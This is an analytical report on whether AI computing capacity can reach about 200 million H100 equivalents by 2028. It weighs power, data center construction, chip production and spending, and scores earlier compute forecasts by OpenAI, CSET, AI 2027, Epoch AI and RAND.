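The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, expects much slower growth. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported that the agency's November outlook projects that this will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives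 average use of 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 114 in 2030.

These averages are not comparable with the facility power in the tables above, which is the most a site could draw. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA puts the capacity of the world's data centers at 120 gigawatts and expects another 120 by the end of the decade. Average use is therefore about half of capacity. Data centers fill up with servers gradually, and their owners often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. The load from AI chips also varies, sometimes by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, and the power supply has to cover the peaks.

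Even when measured by capacity, the IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with the chip forecast. The agency expects AI to take about three-quarters of the new capacity, or 90 gigawatts over roughly four years. If AI capacity grows at a steady pace, it will have gained about 47 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At 0.6 kilowatts per H100e, that would power another 78 million H100e and bring the running stock to about 110 million instead of 166 million. The running stock would not approach 200 million until around the end of 2030.

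Both projections could be right if AI chips took over space from other computing, or if tens of millions of H100e sat unused until data centers were built for them, but neither seems likely. To take over enough space, AI chips would need about another 33 gigawatts, more than 40% of all the capacity that other computing now uses.

The IEA's pace implies about 22 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year, well below the roughly 33 gigawatts needed by the chips on course to be sold in 2026. The IEA and Epoch AI also disagree about 2025. The IEA estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50%, while Epoch AI estimates that the chip stock tripled, which should have roughly doubled its power needs. Some AI chips sit in data centers that the IEA doesn't class as AI-focused, and many probably draw much less than their rated power, but this may not explain the whole difference.

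Forecasts for the US are also fairly low. In 2025, Anthropic expected US AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a report by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI, which forecast that US AI capacity would grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. But the large US AI sites that Epoch AI tracks already account for 10.3 gigawatts, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

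Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment, has a much higher forecast. It expects American data center load to grow from 80 gigawatts in 2025 to 150 in 2028, according to Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026). The 2025 figure is two-thirds of the IEA's current total for the whole world, so Bloom is probably counting more broadly than the IEA does.

### What delays a site

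A large data center needs a grid connection or its own power plant, as well as transformers, permits and thousands of workers. A shortage of any one of these can keep the whole site from opening. The equipment and connections can take longer than the building:

| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Data center building | about 2 years |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks |
| Transformer that connects a power plant to the grid | 144 weeks |
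| Grid connection for a new US power plant | more than 5 years |

The first three figures are from Global Data Center Hub (2026), *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, which cites a Wood Mackenzie survey for its transformer data. A transformer with a 128-week wait had to be ordered by July 2026 to arrive by the end of 2028. Developers therefore order power equipment years before they have a customer. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before signing a contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

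The last figure, from National Law Review's *How the Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies*, is for power plants, which must wait while grid operators study their effect on the network. Works in Progress gives a median wait of under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centers join separate queues for large users. In Texas, that queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 a year later, and data centers made up 77% of it. Many of these requests are speculative, but they still delay the serious projects behind them.

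Companies that want to avoid the queue by generating their own electricity face a shortage of gas turbines. Customers have ordered 110 gigawatts of turbines, but factories can make only 60 to 70. Mitsubishi Power has sold out through 2028, and GE Vernova's contracts grew from 46 to 83 gigawatts during 2025.

Labor is another constraint. Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę. Gigantyczne centra danych potrzebują już własnych elektrowni* reported that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will need more than 7,500 workers at its busiest. Martucci's (2026) *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* found that shortages of skilled workers and equipment threatened even projects backed by large technology companies.

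Permits also became harder to get. According to Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*, the property firm CBRE counted 5.99 gigawatts under construction in the US at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 a year earlier, as developers waited for permits, zoning approvals and power. The decline seems to have been brief, because by mid-2026 CBRE counted 7.48 gigawatts in the eight largest markets.

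Public opposition may last longer. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, although the IEA has not yet found a clear link between data center growth and electricity prices. In Utah, protests and lawsuits have delayed a project called Stratos that could eventually use 9 gigawatts, more than the entire state uses, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. After the midterm elections in November 2026, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new political risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

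The 191 gigawatts overstates the effect on the chip forecast because developers would never have built most of it. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026) reported that American developers had disclosed plans for 241 gigawatts by the end of 2025, of which a third, about 80 gigawatts, was under active development. The path to 200 million H100e requires about 105 gigawatts of new capacity for the chips sold in 2027 and 2028. If the US builds three-quarters of that, matching its share of advanced AI clusters in 2025, it needs about 79 gigawatts. The active projects would barely cover this, and some won't finish by 2028 or aren't for AI. Opposition would therefore matter most if it stopped projects already under development.

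### Ways around the grid

Many developers now plan to generate electricity on site. The energy research firm Currence found that fewer than 10% of announced sites would rely wholly or partly on their own power, but that these sites made up nearly half of announced capacity (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Elon Musk's company powered Colossus 2, in Memphis, partly with gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, perhaps to get permits sooner. The plans are getting much larger. Hyperion is to have seven gas plants and three large battery sites. An 8-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Ohio, which should start operating in 2028, will need at least 10 gigawatts of new generation.

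By August 2026, companies had planned about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers in the US, 11 in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. In its earlier report on AI and energy, the IEA found that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. It expected on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, enough for 25 to 45 million H100e at 0.6 kilowatts each.

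On-site plants also need spare turbines in case one fails or the load jumps. The IEA estimates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. Powering 27 gigawatts of data centers would therefore take 35 to 46 gigawatts of turbines, more than half of what the world's factories can make in a year.

Flexible connections could provide more power without new plants. Grid operators plan for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so most grids have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center could connect sooner if it agreed to use less power or switch to batteries or generators during peak hours. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

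The International Energy Agency estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, according to *IEA* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM. Better grid equipment and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects connect in the near term. Most of them are not data centers, and regulators would have to change the rules grid by grid, so the gain for AI by 2028 is likely to be a small fraction of the 1,600 gigawatts.

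Building abroad adds little by 2028. The largest foreign site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data is OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which should reach 2 million H100e around the start of 2028. With sites in Malaysia, Portugal and Indonesia, the total comes to about 3 million, or 1.5% of the forecast 200 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states offer energy and capital, but that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. War could also slow projects in the Gulf region, and the IEA reports that data centers in conflict zones have been attacked.

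### What the dated site plans add up to

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company documents to estimate when each phase of a large data center will open. Adding up the 50 sites with present or dated future capacity in its June 2026 data gives:

| Date | Capacity of the 50 sites in H100e |
|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | 8.8 million |
| End of 2026 | 12.9 million |
| End of 2027 | 21.4 million |
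| April 2028 | 29.5 million |

The last row includes Hyperion and the UAE campus, as well as expansions of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Google's in Fort Wayne. The increase in early 2028 is so large partly because several phases are dated January 1, which probably means around then.

If installation takes three months, these sites held about 35% of the world's operating stock in mid-2026. If they still have that share in April 2028, the operating stock will be about 84 million H100e. The path to 200 million sold requires about 98 million in operation by then, and additions that double every nine months would bring the operating stock to about 120 million. The plans are a couple of months behind the slower path and about half a year behind the faster one.

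Those plans were incomplete, however. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025), so some sites that will open in 2028 had hardly started by June 2026. Several of OpenAI's Stargate sites were under construction but had no capacity listed for a specific date, although Epoch AI expected the American Stargate sites to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100e in the June data and 637,000 in Kiplinger's November ranking. By September, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

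The IEA's satellite survey gives a similar rate of growth. It tracks 93 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts in September 2026 and about 50 gigawatts when complete, almost three times as much. Power use at the US sites that Epoch AI tracks should more than triple by 2028. The lists overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

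Estimates for individual sites are rough. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from the size and number of its cooling fans. Jacobs reported in *A new map reveals the true scale* that this can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans run. Random errors should partly cancel out across 50 sites, but a mistaken assumption about fans in general would not.

Schedules are a bigger problem because delays are much more common than early openings. Research firm Sightline Climate found that of 110 data center projects due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late. About 16 gigawatts was due in the US that year, but only 5 was under construction. Sims (2026) reported in *Nearly half of US data centers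 planned for 2026 are facing delays* that more than 25 gigawatts was due in 2027 and less than 10 was under construction. Currence published almost identical figures in July, so the two firms probably used the same data.

Fairwater Wisconsin may be one of the delayed sites. In January 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach about 5 million H100e by the end of 2027. The June data list only 890,000 by February 2027 and no dated phase after that. Kiplinger's ranking for 2030 lists the site at 4.5 million.

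If 36% of the capacity that the 50 sites plan to add were not ready by April 2028, the sites would have about 22 million H100e, which implies an operating stock of about 63 million worldwide. This is probably too pessimistic, since Epoch AI bases its dates on visible construction and not just on announcements. Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs is similarly cautious about the wider market, expecting only 50% to 60% of planned data center capacity to come online.

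### Is power the main limit?

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Works in Progress) argues that electricity is the main bottleneck, but that America's problem is connecting new plants and data centers to the grid, not a lack of energy. It quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that power limits AI. *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026) also calls electricity a bottleneck and points out that utilities have little recent experience of growth. American electricity demand rose by only 1.4% in total between 2010 and 2021.

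Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy for the British government for eight years, argues in *AI is going to run out of power* that companies would need to invest much more in power now to sustain AI's growth over the longer term. If US data centers for AI grew tenfold from 2025 to 2030 and tenfold again by 2035, they would reach 500 gigawatts and need more electricity each year than all American customers now buy. This is a good argument against extending the trend into the 2030s, but a weaker one against its lasting through 2028.

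Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reported the insurance broker Howden's finding that data center power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. This widely cited comparison is weaker evidence of a power shortage because data centers started from a small share of electricity use and should still account for only about 3% of the world's total in 2030. A grid can serve one fast-growing customer for years if it has some spare capacity in the right places.

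Dylan Patel thinks the US can scale up its power supply and chip production will limit AI before power does. In March 2026, he estimated that the US would add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity that year. Google was already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. In a December 2025 newsletter, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI also argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

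The price of gas turbines supports Patel's view. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, so even with 70% more capacity than necessary, the turbines for a one-gigawatt data center would cost about $1 billion. Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year. Opening the data center three months earlier would therefore bring in about $2.5 billion in extra rent, more than twice the cost of the turbines.

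High bids cannot quickly increase the number of turbines, though. If half of the 60 gigawatts needed for the chips sold in 2028 came from on-site gas, with 50% extra for reliability, developers would need 45 gigawatts of turbines. That is about two-thirds of what factories can make, and utilities want turbines too. If additions doubled every nine months, developers would need 80 gigawatts on the same assumptions, which is more than the industry can produce.

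Recent construction also seems closer to Patel's figure than to Sightline's. If three-quarters of the chips sold in 2026 go to US data centers, they will need about 25 gigawatts. If only 8 to 11 gigawatts opened that year, most of the new chips would be idle, and GPU rental prices would be unlikely to have risen by 30% in early 2026. Sightline and Currence may miss smaller sites and chips that go into existing data centers.

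Patel is probably right about 2027, because much of the equipment is already on order. Power becomes a more serious constraint in 2028. Companies could plausibly find 60 gigawatts that year by combining gas, batteries, flexible connections and existing capacity, but 106 gigawatts looks out of reach.

### When chips arrive before buildings

Companies order chips and buildings separately, so chips can still arrive when a building is late. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company had AI chips it could not install because it lacked finished data centers, according to Rzeczpospolita.

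Longer delays would greatly reduce the number of chips running at the end of 2028. With 200 million H100e sold and a stock that doubles every 11 months, about 166 million would be running after a three-month delay, but only 137 million after a six-month delay. With the six-month delay, the newspaper's forecast would match the number of chips sold, but almost a third of them would not yet be running in data centers.

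Leaving chips idle until a data center is ready is expensive. One gigawatt of facility power supports about 340,000 B200s, which cost over $12 billion at the prices Epoch AI uses. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, the same computing capacity costs about 15% less after six months, so a buyer whose chips sit idle that long loses nearly $2 billion, plus the rent they would have earned. Buyers facing such delays would soon postpone new orders to match their building schedules, and quarterly additions to the chip stock would fall.

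A company without enough power for all its chips can also replace old ones with more efficient ones. The 4.3 million H100e of H100s and H200s sold through October 2025 need about 7.5 gigawatts. At 0.6 kilowatts per H100e, the same power would run 12.5 million H100e of newer chips, a gain of about 8 million. Many older data centers would need new cooling and wiring first, because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to quadruple again by 2027.

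## How earlier compute forecasts turned out

Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 that added up chips, factories and power have mostly turned out somewhat too low. Two older, better-known analyses are less reliable guides. The growth rate OpenAI measured in 2018 soon ended. In 2022, two researchers correctly predicted that this growth rate would end, but they expected too little growth afterwards.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

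OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many operations it took to train well-known AI models. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which it usually assumed was a third of their peak. For AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, both methods gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used about 300,000 times as many.

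OpenAI's best-fitting line showed training compute doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. OpenAI had first published the figure as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* gives that earlier figure. The 0.1-month correction raises a five-year projection by about 40%.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the line to the end of 2021, when the largest model should have used about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Continuing it from there shows how far later models fell behind:

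| Model | Release | Operations on the trend line | Operations used | Time behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 22 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 34 months |

By July 2025 the trend's projection was about 1,000 times too high. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing them, but those models are unlikely to have been a thousand times larger. In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning.

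OpenAI's data covered a period when developers started with very little compute. AlexNet was trained on two gaming GPUs in less than a week. Until 2014 most of the models in the data used one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 large projects used 10 to 100. Researchers were learning to run more chips in parallel, and OpenAI believed that even the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware costing only a few million dollars. A budget that small can grow tenfold in a year, but it can't keep growing at that rate for many years.

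OpenAI wrote that growth could continue for "several more years" if there was enough economic incentive, but that cost would eventually limit it. It did not predict that the trend would last until 2025, and it gave no end date or range, so its forecast is hard to judge right or wrong. The table instead tests the forecast readers would have made by simply extending the trend.

### The limits that CSET expected

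Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued within two months of OpenAI's analysis that experiments growing this fast would soon cost too much. Lohn and Musser, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, worked out the dates in January 2022. They priced training at Google's cloud rates, which put the largest model on the trend line at about $450 million at the end of 2021. If prices stay constant, the number of months until the cost reaches C is

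months = 3.4 × log₂(C / $450 million)

Under the formula, a single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, after 17 months. By June 2026, a model would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion from chip supply. They estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year, 28 million of them from Nvidia. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would need all the world's data center chips for three years. Their supply estimate was about ten times too high. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* cites reports that Nvidia shipped 2.64 million data center GPUs in 2022 and 3.76 million in 2023. Lohn and Musser had assumed that data centers' share of Nvidia's revenue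 was also their share of its chips, although they warned that data center chips cost more. The mistake barely affects their conclusion, because at a 3.4-month doubling time, a tenfold error in supply moves the limit by only eleven months.

CSET's *AI and Compute* predicted that the compute used in the largest training runs would stop doubling every 3.4 months within two to three years, if it had not already. This was correct, and GPT-3 was evidence that the trend had already broken. The paper also expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms and hardware than on huge increases in compute, and it advised governments to invest in researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. CSET's *How important is compute to the future of AI* later repeated that growth in the largest models' computing needs was slowing. Yet Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much training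 compute as GPT-3, which means compute doubled about every six months for five years.

The cost argument ruled out growth of more than tenfold a year, but it did not rule out fivefold growth. At the cloud price Lohn and Musser used, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $2.6 billion, far less than the search for the Higgs boson, and chips have since become cheaper per operation.

Their engineering argument has held up less well. They thought that coordinating traffic between processors was probably the main obstacle to larger models, and noted that some experts doubted developers could split the work across many more processors. The largest system they described had 4,480 GPUs. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s, and by March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips.

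### AI 2027's forecast of the chip stock

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, from April 2025, is the closest precedent for the New York Times forecast because it also predicts the world's chip stock in H100e. Its growth rate of 2.25 times a year combines growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency and 1.65 times in chip production.

Chip efficiency here means computing power per area of silicon. Dean took the 1.35 figure from an Epoch AI trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but to contain 2.4 times as much silicon. Efficiency would therefore grow 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

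Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. Suppliers were planning to expand both by about 60% a year. He thought they would beat those plans and double their output each year, but he divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, so his forecast was that production would grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year.

The table compares his stock figures with Epoch AI's count of chips sold:

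| Date | AI 2027 | Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 million H100e | 1.6 million |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Mid-2026 | 27 million (interpolated) | about 32 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | not yet known |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | not yet known |

The first two rows were estimates of past values when Dean published them. His prediction for the end of 2025 was about 10% too low, and by mid-2026 the stock was nearly 20% above his projection. The stock probably passed 40 million in the autumn of 2026, two or three months earlier than he predicted.

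The 2025 result makes Dean's forecast look better than it was, because two errors partly cancelled out. His starting stock was about a quarter too high by Epoch AI's count, mostly because he assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023, a period Epoch AI barely covers. He expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. If he had applied his growth rate to Epoch AI's starting figure, he would have predicted only 14 million H100e.

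He also underestimated the growth in chip production and overestimated the growth in chip efficiency. He expected the total area of AI chips produced in 2025 to be 1.6 times that of 2024, but the four largest American designers spent 2.3 times as much on logic dies. He expected efficiency to rise by a factor of about 1.35, but each wafer yielded only about 1.2 times as many H100e. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity, as Dean had expected before he adjusted his forecast for more difficult production.

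#### The two definitions of H100e

Dean measured H100e using total processing performance, which accounts for both speed and the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI uses that metric for price-performance but not for H100e. It notes that the choice makes little difference for most chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

The main exception is Nvidia's B300. If its fast 4-bit arithmetic counts, B300s that Epoch AI counts as a million H100 equivalents would be about 1.5 million in Dean's count. These chips made up most of the capacity Nvidia was selling by the end of 2025, so the difference is growing.

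Dean also excluded chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. Taken literally, this leaves out Nvidia's H20, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, chips below that threshold total about 0.8 million H100e by the end of 2024. The two differences work in opposite directions and were probably similar in size at the end of 2025, so they don't change the conclusion for that year. By the end of 2026, Dean's measure should give the larger total, which would make his forecast look even more cautious.

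The date of the count can matter more than the definition. In early January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, without complete figures for the last quarter. Dean's forecast of 18 million would have looked too high against that total.

#### Power, spending and OpenAI's compute

AI 2027 also predicts what the chips would cost and how companies would use them. Dean expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, but Epoch AI's method gives about 30 gigawatts for a chip stock only slightly larger than he predicted. He allowed 1,000 watts for each H100 and its share of the data center, while Epoch AI used 1,700 watts in 2024. He also expected AI data center spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but spending was already close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.

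His estimate for the leading developer was close. Using OpenAI as the example, he predicted it would have 9% of a stock of 18 million H100e around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI later estimated 1.74 million.

The predicted training runs are harder to check. Dean expected one of 10²⁷ operations by May 2025 and another of 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, which used half as many operations as the smaller predicted run. Dean had labelled his section on how companies would use compute "exploratory and uncertain", and his section on chip production "uncertain but informed".

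#### Wafer limits after 2027

Dean expected a shortage of logic wafers to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year after 2027. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2023. If that share doubled every year, it would be 12% in 2025, which is what Epoch AI later estimated, and nearly half in 2027. After that, AI companies would no longer be able to get many more wafers by taking them from other customers.

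Nobody can test this before 2028. If efficiency still improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, additions would grow by a factor of only 1.7 in 2028, from Dean's 60 million H100e in 2027 to about 100 million. The stock would then reach about 200 million H100e at the end of the year. Dean's numbers therefore agree with the New York Times forecast on the total, but they imply that additions would by then double every 16 months instead of every nine.

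### Epoch AI on scaling through 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each input that might run short, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could get, and the largest training run that share would allow:

| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
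| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, with power the first limit and chips the next. Its median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100e for a single run, so the world's total stock would have to be several times larger.

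The conclusion is about 2030, but some of the supply estimates behind it can already be checked. For 2024, Epoch AI cited expectations of 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments. Its later sales data show 2.7 million H100s and H200s, which it counts together. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have brought it to about 87,000 wafers a month, but the actual figure for the end of 2026 is around 130,000. Epoch AI had allowed for chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and packaging has grown at close to the top of that range.

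The power forecast is harder to assess because Epoch AI's own estimates lead to different conclusions. Its central estimate was that US data centers would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, up from 3 at the end of 2023. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures gives about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If three-quarters of the world's running chips were in the US by then, they needed about 18 gigawatts, nearly three times as much, and the forecast was much too low. But the 2025 report by Epoch AI and EPRI put US capacity at only about 5 gigawatts, which would make the forecast about right.

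So far, packaging and memory have limited chip production before power did, whereas Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit in 2030. That forecast could still prove correct, since power becomes a more serious problem around 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again forecast that growth would continue to the end of the decade. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

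### RAND's power forecast

In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim of the research organization RAND extrapolated the growth in chip supply to estimate how much electricity the chips would require. According to RAND's summary, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), AI data centers could need another 10 gigawatts in 2025, and a total of 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 by 2030. These figures apply only if chip supply keeps growing exponentially. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* includes this condition, but shorter summaries often omit it.

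The estimate for 2025 was probably too low. If the world's AI chips needed about 30 gigawatts at the end of that year and half that at the start, their power demand grew by about 15 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a total of just over 10 gigawatts, but this appears to cover only the chips, not servers, cooling or electrical losses.

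The accuracy of the 2027 forecast depends on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Chips sold by the end of 2026 should need about 63 gigawatts, so the forecast is within 10% if it refers to the start. If it refers to the end, demand will be far above the forecast. Demand here means the power all the chips need, including some that will still be waiting for it.

RAND also expected training to require up to 1 gigawatt at a single location by 2028. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle had about 1.1 gigawatts by mid-2026. A site of that size therefore existed a year and a half before 2028, although its owner might not use all of that power for one training run.

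### How much these cases say about 2028

Extrapolating from a short period of fast growth is still an easy mistake. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, which included the surge of 2023. Applying that rate to the mid-2025 stock gives about 42 million H100e for mid-2026, more than a quarter above the count of 32 to 33 million. Epoch AI had not offered the rate as a forecast. The nine-month doubling comes from a calmer period than OpenAI's trend did, but that period is less than three years long.

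The more recent supply forecasts were too low largely because suppliers expanded faster than they had announced. TSMC's packaging capacity in 2028 could therefore exceed its current plans. The past forecasts are weaker evidence that the supply of lithography machines or power plants will exceed plans, because both take much longer to add.

These successes are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Dean used Epoch AI's efficiency trend and thanked Pilz and Heim for their help, and most of the scores here rely on Epoch AI's data. All three forecasts were made during the same boom, so a single surge in spending could have made them all too low. Nobody has yet tested this kind of forecast in a slump.

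AI 2027's compute projection was almost 20% too low about eighteen months after the last full year of data. A 20% error in either direction would put the central forecast for the end of 2028 between about 225 and 325 million H100e, still above 200 million. But the 2028 forecast extends thirty months past the latest count, and one case can't show how large such errors usually are, so the wider range of 155 to 485 million is safer.

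The record is least informative about what happens when several inputs run short together. Packaging and then memory were scarce in 2025 and 2026, but the chip stock grew faster than Dean predicted, partly because AI companies took supplies from other buyers. By 2028, AI companies will already be using most of the memory and packaging and a large share of the advanced wafers. They will also need far more outside money and power than in any year these forecasts have covered.

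## Turning the checks into a forecast that can be scored

Money, chip production and power each limit how much computing capacity companies can add in a year, and the tightest of the three sets the total. Combining rough ranges for the three limits gives additions of about 100 million H100e in 2028, which would bring the sold stock to a little over 200 million by the end of the year. Additions would have to reach 177 million, far more than this estimate, to keep doubling every nine months.

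### Combining the limits

Once all three limits are in H100e, the rule is simple:

additions = the smallest of (money limit, chip limit, power limit)

Buyers are on course to add about 28 million H100e in 2026. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much capacity every year and spending grows 1.5-fold a year, they could pay for about 120 million in 2028. With the same gains per dollar, they could pay for about 70 million if spending in 2028 were only 1.3 times that of 2026, and 205 million if spending grew slightly more than 1.9-fold a year.

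TSMC's packaging plans would support about 140 million H100e in 2028. The supply of 3-nanometer wafers is harder to convert to H100e. If AI gets 70% of about 4 million wafers, that is enough for nearly 200 million H100e when only the AI chips use those wafers, or 100 million by Dylan Patel's count, which includes the other chips a data center needs.

A plausible range for new power capacity is 45 to 100 gigawatts, which would run 75 to 165 million H100e at 0.6 kilowatts each. Chips sold in 2028 need power about three months later, so the relevant sites are those that open between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

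| Limit on additions in 2028, in millions of H100e | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 120 | 70–205 |
| Chip production | 135 | 90–200 |
| Power and data centers | 110 | 75–165 |

These ranges are based on judgment. The lowest middle estimate is 110 million, but additions will probably be lower because any of the three limits could be tighter than expected. If the limits are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding 100 million is 71% for money, 89% for chips and 65% for power, and the chance that all three exceed it is 41%.

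The limits tend to move together. When demand for AI is strong, the same companies spend more on chips, offer to pay for memory production lines and order turbines. A slump would reduce all three. Shortages also spread from one limit to another. Scarce memory makes chips more expensive, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them.

| Correlation between the limits | Middle estimate of additions in 2028 | 90% range |
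|---|---|---|
| None | 95 million | 65–130 million |
| 0.5 | 100 million | 65–150 million |
| Perfect | 110 million | 70–165 million |

Correlation among the three limits mostly raises the top of the range, because a boom can then lift all of them at once. It hardly changes the bottom, because one tight limit is enough to hold additions down.

Nobody has measured the correlation, but 0.5 seems reasonable. If the sold stock is about 110 million H100e at the end of 2027, it would then reach about 210 million a year later, with a 90% range of 160 to 270 million. The chance of passing 200 million would be about 60%.

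### What companies can still change

The limits for 2028 are already partly fixed, because many projects take years. Epoch AI has estimated lead times, meaning the time from planning a project to using the result. The last column works back from the end of 2028, allowing ten weeks for a finished wafer to become a chip on sale:

| Project | Lead time | Latest start that could still matter in 2028 |
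|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year | mid-2028 |
| Ordinary data center | 1–2 years | end of 2026 to end of 2027 |
| Very large data center | 1–3 years | end of 2025 to end of 2027 |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years | end of 2025 to end of 2026 |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 years | October 2026 |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | autumn 2023 to autumn 2024 |

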